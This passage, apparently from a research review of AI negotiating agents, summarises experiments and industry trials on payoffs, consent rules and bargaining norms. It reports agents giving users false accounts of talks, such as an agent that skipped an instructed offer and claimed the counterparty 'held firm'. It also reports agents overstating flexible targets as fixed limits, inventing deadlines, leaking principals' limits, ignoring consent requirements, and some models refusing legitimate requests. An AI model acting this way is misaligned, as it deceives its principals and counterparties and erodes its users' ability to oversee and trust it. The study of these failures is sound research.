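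When the user stayed involved, opening offers became more extreme in four of the seven games and less extreme in one. Agents that opened with more extreme offers tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.39). Concessions became smaller in six games, partly because talks were longer. Agents with a user spread their concessions over an average of 5.0 offers, compared with 2.9 for agents alone.

Preference hardening rose from 2.9 to 17.4 percent of runs. In one run, the user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the counterparty that it was "non-negotiable". Such a claim can cause a deadlock that neither principal wants. Suppose a bicycle seller hopes for $55 but would take $40, and the buyer can pay at most $50. If the seller's agent presents $55 as a fixed limit and the buyer believes it, the buyer will leave and they will lose the $10 surplus from a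 deal. Hardening was only weakly correlated with payoffs (0.08), so users gained little from taking that risk.

Part of the increase may come from agents having more opportunities to harden preferences, which they can do only when someone has expressed a preference flexibly. In the widget sale, a seller's agent without a user had the production cost and the goal of higher profit, but no target price. An involved user could suggest several targets during the talks, and the agent could overstate any of them.

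### Misconduct towards both sides

Misconduct towards the counterparty rose from 2.6 percent of runs without a user to 5.5 percent with one. Most of it was factual errors. For example, one agent said the counterparty had raised its offer by $1,000, when the offer had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. Unfounded claims of urgency, which are closer to a contentious tactic, rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. Longer talks gave agents more chances to go wrong, but they explain only about a third of the overall increase.

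These figures leave out preference hardening, which Pan and colleagues consider a potentially legitimate tactic. If they had counted it, the rate of misconduct towards the counterparty would have been at least 17 percent when a user was involved.

Agents misled their own users in 14.3 percent of runs, usually with a false or incomplete report of the talks. The rate was 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 50 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Without Haiku, the average would be about 9 percent.

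In one run of the $100 game, the user told the agent to offer $42, and to accept the counterparty's demand for $43 only if that offer failed. The agent agreed, but then accepted $43 without making the offer. It told the user that the counterparty had "held firm", and the user approved the deal. The false report cost the user at most a dollar, but the user had no way of knowing that the agent had ignored the instruction.

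### Advice compared with mere presence

The researchers also tested users who did less. A *passive user* gives the agent the preferences at the start, answers every later question with "I'll leave it to you" and approves every deal. An *opening-only user* gives real advice before the talks and is passive after that.

| User | Change in payoff | Misconduct towards the user | Misconduct towards the counterparty |
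|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% (no clear change) | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening-only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Fully involved | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

An agent with a passive user had the same information as an agent working alone and earned about the same. The payoff gain therefore came from the user's advice, and advice given only before the talks produced about half of it. Much of the misconduct appeared even when the user gave no advice. Human representatives usually bargain harder when they have to answer to constituents, but having a user to answer to did not by itself get these agents better terms.

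The advice came from a capable language model, and a person who rarely haggles might add less. When Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.6 Terra in the role of the user, the gain in the $100 game fell from 25 to 11 percent, but the gain in the bicycle sale rose from 15 to 20 percent. These figures are averages for three of the agent models.

Agents with and without a user also learned the principal's preferences in different ways, which could have explained the misconduct. Pan and colleagues tested this by giving four models the preferences directly while keeping the user involved. The rate of misconduct towards users was 15.8 percent, compared with 13.4 percent for the same models in the ordinary version, so this difference does not seem to be the cause.

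Removing the consent step reduced misconduct towards users from 13.4 to 4.3 percent. Agents often misreport a deal when they ask for approval, and an agent that needs no approval has less to report, so the drop does not mean that consent is harmful. Letting users read the messages between the agents did not reduce misconduct (13.9 percent), although those users could more easily notice it.

An agent does the bargaining in every version, so testing the effect of delegation would require a version in which the user haggles directly. The model that plays the user could take the agent's place, but only a study of real people could show how their behaviour changes when they delegate.

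### Misconduct that did not raise payoffs

None of the six kinds of misconduct had a meaningful relationship with the agent's payoff, and the largest positive correlation was 0.03. Pan and colleagues conclude that the misconduct is a failure, not a way of winning better terms. The results for passive users fit this conclusion, since misconduct rose and payoffs did not.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because agents may resort to false claims when talks are going badly. Suppose most agents earn $50, and an agent heading for $40 invents a deadline and gets $45. The false deadline gained the agent $5, but it still earned less than most agents, so cases like this could hide a real benefit from false claims.

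Researchers could test this by adding a false claim to some negotiations at random. Liu used a similar method to study a different mistake, revealing the principal's limit. Software added a sentence with that disclosure to the agent's first message, then ran the negotiation again. When both versions ended in a deal, the disclosure reduced the principal's gain by about 30 percent of the best achievable gain.

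Misconduct may also serve a purpose other than the user's payoff. The agent that skipped the $42 offer, for example, finished the talks sooner and got its deal approved. At least some false claims also do not look like simple confusion. In another run, an agent warned the counterparty that both sides could end up with nothing unless they closed the gap quickly, although its private notes recorded that 30 of the 40 turns remained.

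Deception could also become more profitable as agents improve. *PieArena* found that agents that lied more than their counterparties took a slightly larger share of the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that training models to earn more from bargaining made them deceptive across several training set-ups. Agents may therefore behave worse if developers train them to win, even where misconduct earns them nothing today.

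### Disloyalty through weakness

A user's advice may have raised payoffs because agents left alone often settle for too little. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), a buyer's agent faced a seller whose opening price was always above the most the buyer would pay. Nearly all the talks ended in a deal, but usually at a price close to that limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash followed a sensible procedure in roughly 90 percent of these tasks and still got poor terms.

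Instructions to fight for the user helped GPT-5.4 the most, by 12 percent of the bargaining zone. With the bicycle limits of $40 and $60, that would save the buyer $2.40.

Agents also give away information. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a rental negotiation in which GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget and lease constraints. The answer was honest, but it could help a landlord set a higher rent. In Liu's benchmark, models revealed their principal's limit in anywhere from 2 to 80 percent of episodes. Almost half of all agreements involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, so a completed deal is poor evidence that an agent served its principal well.

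An agent can avoid leaks by refusing to discuss almost anything, but that also fails the principal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tests for both problems with PrincipalBench. Li works for Pine AI, which sells an agent that negotiates bills. In one of the paper's examples, a car seller's agent reveals the seller's $12,000 minimum, then agrees to $11,500 under pressure and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated". Other tests check whether an agent will carry out its principal's ordinary requests, such as summarizing the principal's notes.

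Nine of the 13 models failed in less than 20 percent of tests. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B failed in 54 to 75 percent, mainly because they refused legitimate requests. The counterparties were also language models, and Li and Shi expect that people could find ways to apply pressure that these counterparties missed.

They also wrote a prompt to make agents more loyal by instructing them to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger, never state a private limit and hold their public positions. The prompt reduced Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25 to 12 percent. Claude Sonnet did no better with it (22 percent) than without it (19 percent), and the models that already refused too much generally got worse.

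When Liu gave the same prompt to another model, Qwen3.5-9B, the model leaked less, but its deal rate fell from 59 to 26 percent. A deal within the mandate was possible in about 90 percent of the scenarios, so most of the lost deals were probably deadlocks. This is some of the most direct evidence that a principal can cause deadlock just by asking for loyalty in wary terms.

Li and Shi point to a similar trade-off in Anthropic's training. Training for business skills and resistance to hostile agents contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

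### What a consent rule can stop

Requiring consent can stop a bad deal if the user sees the real terms. In one PRESENT run, an agent told its user that a proposed deal would give them two hats and a ball, but the ball would go to the other side. The agent later noticed the mismatch and blamed the system. The software attached the exact terms to the approval request, and the user refused the deal.

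That protection did not help the user whose agent skipped the $42 offer, because the terms were accurate and only the agent's account of the negotiation was false. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a general problem with approving agents' actions: the action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Similarly, a user with a $60 budget who sees a price of $58 for the bicycle can't tell that the seller would have taken $40.

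The user may not know whose interests the agent serves. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a shopping agent whose provider secretly instructs it to favour certain sellers. The user could approve every purchase without learning that a lower price was available.

Consent at the end of the talks also comes too late to undo a threat or the disclosure of a secret. Liu tested software that blocked binding steps the principal had not authorized. Deals beyond the principal's limit fell from 4 percent of episodes to zero, but disclosures of private information did not fall, because the software did not inspect messages. Preventing disclosures would require checking each message before the agent sends it.

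The counterparty gets even less protection from the principal's consent. A principal who likes the price may approve a deal that the agent won by inventing a deadline. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that even a principal who has promised to deal fairly depends on how the agent interprets that promise during the talks.

### When to refer a decision back

More frequent referrals would give the principal more control, but also more to read. If a tenant's agent bargains with ten landlords and each makes five offers, approving every response would take 50 decisions. Zhu and colleagues compared advisers, coaches and delegates, and found that many people like to stay in control. Still, few would consider all 50 decisions carefully. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up reviewing agents' actions because of fatigue, time pressure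 or too much information. Their repeated approvals were therefore weak evidence of what they wanted.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a proposal from Microsoft to refer only important or uncertain actions to people. It also warns that attackers could flood users with requests until they approve them without looking. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends that users set limits in advance and let software enforce them. Anthropic's coding agent can instead show the user a complete plan to approve before it starts work. The results for opening-only users suggest that a similar conversation before bargaining could provide much of the benefit of a user's advice with fewer interruptions.

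The limits can include a range in which the agent must ask before agreeing, like the one in Ethan's mandate for his hospital bill. Depending on the model, agents in Liu's benchmark ignored a consent requirement in 2 to 23 percent of episodes, by making a deal in that range or sharing a protected document without asking. Some principals also tightened their limits during the talks, and 13 percent of the deals that followed met the old limit but not the new one. Software that stores the current limits and checks them before each binding step could stop both kinds of unauthorized deal.

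Consent rules do less to prevent deadlock, because an agent that rejects a good offer leaves the principal with nothing to approve. A mandate could require the agent to refer the counterparty's last offer to the principal before walking away, with the software showing the exact terms. If a seller hoped for $55 and the agent presented that as a fixed limit, the seller could then see the buyer's offer of $50 and accept it. But a counterparty that knows about this rule has less reason to believe the agent's "final" offers, so the principal would give up some bargaining power in return for fewer lost deals.

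## Trials with real goods and deployed systems

The principals in Pan and colleagues' experiment were language models with nothing of their own to gain or lose, but the 69 employees in Anthropic's Project Deal had to hand over real belongings and accept what their agents had bought. One employee received a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Trials like this come closest to ordinary use, but they are few, and most of the detailed evidence comes from companies that build or use the agents.

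### Four versions of one market

Anthropic gave each employee a budget of $100 and ran the market four times in parallel in December 2025, with the same people, goods and mandates. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the four runs was real, an all-Opus run, and employees learned which one only after answering a survey about all four.

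In the real run, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They had listed more than 500 items, so most went unsold, but that doesn't mean most talks deadlocked. Some items may have attracted no buyer, or only buyers who would not have paid the seller's minimum.

The same goods were offered in every run, so the researchers could compare an item's price under different agents. A seller represented by Opus instead of Haiku got $2.68 more on average, and a buyer represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid the same owner $65 for the broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Employees also completed about two more deals each with Opus. The price estimates cover only completed sales, and they could overstate Opus's advantage if it was better at finding promising trading partners.

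An agent could get better terms without applying more pressure. Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku opened at $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. Much of the difference came from the opening price and the number of interested buyers, neither of which requires a threat or a lie.

The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. A satisfaction survey is therefore a poor way to find out whether an agent has been outbargained. The similar ratings may also mean that hard bargaining between agents provokes less retaliation than it did in Mell and colleagues' experiment, where people faced the tough agent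 themselves.

### What aggressive sellers gained

Some employees wanted a gentle agent, including one who did not want coworkers to see them as a haggler. But another employee asked for one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then compared those employees' results with everyone else's.

Items from aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid about 56 cents more. Neither difference was statistically significant. Aggressive sellers did get roughly $6 more for each item they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews.

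To account for those asking prices, Anthropic measured how far each sale price fell between the seller's minimum and asking price. Suppose one seller asks $60 for a bicycle and would take $40, while another asks $90 for a better bicycle and would take $60. If the bicycles sell for $50 and $75, the second seller earns $25 more, but both prices fall halfway up their ranges, so by this measure neither agent bargained harder. With this adjustment, the gain from aggressive instructions shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

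The adjustment makes sense if aggressive sellers asked for more only because they owned more valuable things. But a high asking price can also be part of bargaining aggressively, and then the adjustment removes some of the effect of aggression. Suppose the owner of the first bicycle asks $80 instead of $60 and sells it for $55 instead of $50. The owner is $5 better off, but the agent's share of the range has fallen from 50 to 37.5 percent. Project Deal is therefore evidence that asking for aggression adds little once the principal has set the prices, but much weaker evidence that the mandate as a whole doesn't matter, because the prices are part of the mandate.

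The estimates are also imprecise. Based on Anthropic's significance figures, the true effect on the chance of a sale could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 18. For aggressive buyers, the plausible effect on the price paid ranges from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved with a stronger model, so the experiment was too small to establish Anthropic's conclusion, for buyers, that the model mattered much more than the instructions.

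Employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways, such as what they owned or how much they wanted to sell it.

### A market in books

Anthropic's Project Swap, published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. It had 201 participants in six offices, according to *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026). Each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

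Participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agents understood their principals. Given any two of the books, an agent agreed with its principal about which was better 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The company considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. It also found that missing information about the participants held the market back more than poor trading did.

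The researchers then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. They told some agents to be ruthless and others to also make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus gained six times as much. If the scale rose evenly from the worst of ten books to the best, ruthlessness would gain about a fifth of a place in the ranking and the better model about one place.

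NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?* reports that cooperative agents sometimes accepted a less preferred book so that every participant would get one. These agents therefore had a second goal besides serving their principals, and the gap of 0.02 is roughly what their principals lost as a result. A friendly agent that served only its own principal might have lost nothing.

The agents' limited knowledge of their principals' tastes may explain why ruthlessness gained so little. Suppose an agent fights for the book it thinks its principal would prefer, and is right 61 percent of the time. If it wins 100 such fights, its principal gets a better book in 61 cases and a worse one in 39, for a net gain of 22. An agent that knew its principal's tastes perfectly would gain 100. Real agents probably do better than this when a preference is strong, but wrong guesses still reduce the gain from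 winning. A longer interview about the principal's tastes might therefore help more than tougher bargaining instructions, and it would not make anyone else worse off.

Hard bargaining should work better when price is the only issue, because an agent can assume without an interview that a seller prefers more money.

### Why instructions mattered more in the MIT competition

In the MIT competition, cold agents lost their principals many deals, whereas aggressive instructions in Project Deal made no clear difference. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a request to negotiate hard and lowball is closer to dominance than to coldness, and dominance had no clear effect on the deal rate in the competition either. Dominant agents did get better terms in completed chair sales, but only by about 5 percent of the bargaining zone. A gain of that relative size on a typical $12 item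 would probably be well under a dollar, which is too small to detect in a market with 69 people.

Alternative partners may explain much of the remaining difference. A failed talk in the competition ended the sale, but an agent in Project Deal that put off one buyer could try another. Suppose an aggressive agent drives away 40 percent of the buyers it talks to and a gentle one drives away 20 percent. With one buyer each, they sell 60 and 80 percent of the time. With three buyers each, the aggressive agent fails only if all three leave, so it sells 94 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for the gentle one. Its talks still fail twice as often, but the difference in sales is much smaller.

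The instructions also varied less than those in the competition. The aggressive request that Anthropic quotes is mild compared with the prompt for The Art of the Deal, and it came from someone who worked with the counterparties.

Friendliness among colleagues is not a convincing explanation by itself. In the $100 mandate game, a tough agent earns most against flexible counterparties, so a market full of obliging coworkers should have rewarded aggressive buyers, but there was no sign that it did. Low stakes could still have mattered, since people trading $12 items with a budget from their employer had little reason to write careful instructions.

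It is harder to judge how literally each model follows its mandate. Agents in the competition were told to rely entirely on the entrant's advice, but those in Project Deal were not, so they may have kept more of Claude's usual behaviour. Anthropic doubts that its agents were ignoring their instructions, and cites one that bargained throughout as "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", as its principal had asked. But an agent can adopt a voice without changing its prices, and in the bicycle sale the cowboy agent met the seller halfway. Comparing the concessions of aggressive and friendly agents would be a more direct test.

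Model strength alone also seems unlikely to explain the difference. In Imas and colleagues' car sale, stronger models had little effect, while instructions mattered a lot. The number of partners, the range of instructions and the small sample could together explain the results even if model strength played no part. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning the same instructions to weak and strong models, and having each model bargain both with a single counterparty and in an open market.

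### Supplier contracts at Walmart

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate with individually, so many of the smaller ones sign standard terms. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek et al., 2022) describes how the retailer used a chatbot from Pactum to bargain with some of them. In a pilot in Canada, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent of suppliers, compared with a target of 20 percent. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5 percent on the spending involved and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After Walmart expanded the system to other countries, the chatbot reached agreement with 68 percent of suppliers.

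These rates are similar to those in the MIT competition, but the similarity means little. Suppliers that reached no deal with the chatbot may have had no room to improve their terms, or may have been too busy to respond. They could also often continue on their existing terms, so a failed negotiation hurt both sides much less than a lost sale would have.

The pilot had no control group of human buyers negotiating with similar suppliers, so the results can't show whether the chatbot was harsher than a person. For many of these suppliers, the realistic alternative was no negotiation, so even a polite chatbot may add haggling. A saving of 1.5 percent on a $100,000 contract is $1,500, which might not cover a buyer's time but easily covers the cost of running a chatbot.

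Van Hoek wrote the article with co-authors from Walmart. The pilot predates the current generation of language-model agents, so it is better evidence that firms can automate this kind of bargaining than of how today's agents behave.

### Shop agents that gave too much away

Agents that sell directly to people have sometimes had the opposite problem and conceded too much. In Project Vend, Anthropic had a modified version of Claude run a small shop at the company, and mischievous employees talked it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic later upgraded the model and revised its instructions. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock.

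The customers in both shops were partly playing a game, and ordinary shoppers would put less effort into outwitting a vending business. Still, the customers, not the agent, did the hard bargaining. This could indirectly lead to harsher agents, because a firm that has lost money this way has good reason to impose a strict price floor, which can also commit its agent to refusing lower offers.

### Clients who take advice from AI

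AI can also make agreement harder when people do the negotiating themselves. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, lawyers report that clients' use of AI has made cases harder to settle. They say it gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers more often. These lawyers work outside the companies that make the models, but they have their own interest in the matter, since clients who consult AI may also be questioning their work, and some of those clients may be right.

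These clients are getting advice, not delegating, but many principals will consult an AI system before they write a mandate. Suppose a client would settle for $40,000 and the other side would pay up to $50,000. If a chatbot persuades the client that the claim is worth $80,000, and the client then refuses anything less than $70,000, the bargaining zone disappears. An agent that follows the new mandate correctly refuses $50,000, and a researcher who knows both limits records no deadlock. But the AI advice has prevented a settlement that both sides would have accepted a week earlier. Studies in which researchers assign the limits cannot detect this kind of harm.

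### Tactics, failed talks and later relations

Prices and deal counts show little about how agents reached their results. The cowboy agent in Project Deal advertised that it had up to $100 to spend on a bicycle. When it found one, it pleaded that it was "just a humble cowpoke" without much money. The plea could count as deception, ingratiation or a joke that everyone understood, and the agent's principal had asked for the cowboy act. In another exchange, about a day out with an employee's dog, an agent apologized for a slow reply and falsely said it had been busy moving into a new home. It is hard to see what the agent gained from this. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person chatting online.

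A count of false statements would include both cases. To measure contentious tactics, researchers would need to code whether each message was meant to make the other side yield, and compare the message with the mandate. They would also need transcripts of failed talks, where threats and walk-aways may be most common. Companies that publish their savings and deal rates seldom publish these transcripts.

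Project Deal's data could give a better count of failed deals than its headline figures do. Employees said in their interviews what prices they wanted for their goods and what they would pay for other people's. Anthropic could use these answers to look for unsold items that a willing buyer could have afforded. The count would need care, because only one of several interested buyers can get a snowboard, and a buyer who spends $80 on a bicycle has only $20 left for everything else.

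Effects on later relations are even harder to observe. Project Deal's market lasted a week, which is too short to show them. A supplier that reluctantly accepts later payment from Walmart may quote a higher price the following year, give its best service to other customers or stop bidding. The first year's savings would not reflect any of these effects. A company could measure them by offering automated negotiation to a random half of its small suppliers and following both groups through the next renewal.

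### Borrowing norms from lawyers and brokers

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how its agents should bargain for people. According to Colliander, the newspaper's sources said the company wanted to learn how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses under discussion include haggling over goods, disputes with customer service and salary offers. Anthropic declined to comment, so these are reported ideas, not published policy.

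Agents held to lawyers' rules could still do a good deal of hard bargaining. The American Bar Association's model rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third party. Its official commentary adds that statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily do not count as statements of material fact. An agent following this rule could not invent a rival buyer, but it could probably claim that its principal would take no less than $55 when the principal would in fact take $40. The rule would ban some of the worst tactics in the experiments but have little effect on preference hardening.

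Anthropic has reportedly explored a document, signed by the user, that confirms the agent's assignment and the rules it must follow. Colliander compares it to a power of attorney. NDTV Profit describes it as digitally signed, which would let a counterparty verify it. Its effect on bargaining would depend on what it revealed. If it proved the agent's limit, it could prevent some deadlocks but would also reward whichever side committed first, as visible mandates do in theory. If it proved only that the agent must not lie about facts, honest claims would be easier to believe, and neither side would have to disclose its limit.

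The company is also reportedly considering how often an agent should check with its principal, and how suspicious it can be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". In Liu's benchmark, instructing one model to treat the other side as an untrustworthy stranger cut its deal rate by more than half.

Project Swap's report offers financial services as another model. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price for a client, and brokers and advisers have to pass licensing exams. Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need similar certification, along with a test of whether an agent has understood its client. That test seems especially useful given how little the book agents learned in five minutes. But both requirements mainly protect the principal. An agent could understand its client perfectly, get the best available price and still treat the counterparty badly, so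 a certificate meant to limit harshness would also have to cover how the agent treats the other side.

Certification would not equalize bargaining power either. Michelle Vaccaro, who led the MIT competition, told the *Financial Times* that strong agents could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative, but warned that the gap could widen if the best agents go mainly to people with the most resources. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents got worse prices and mostly did not notice, so they would have had little reason to complain or switch.

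A company's norms bind only its own agents. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes across platforms. Suppose a tenant's agent follows a rule against inventing rival offers, and a landlord's agent from another provider invents one. The tenant's provider can't discipline the landlord's agent, and the landlord's provider may have no such rule.
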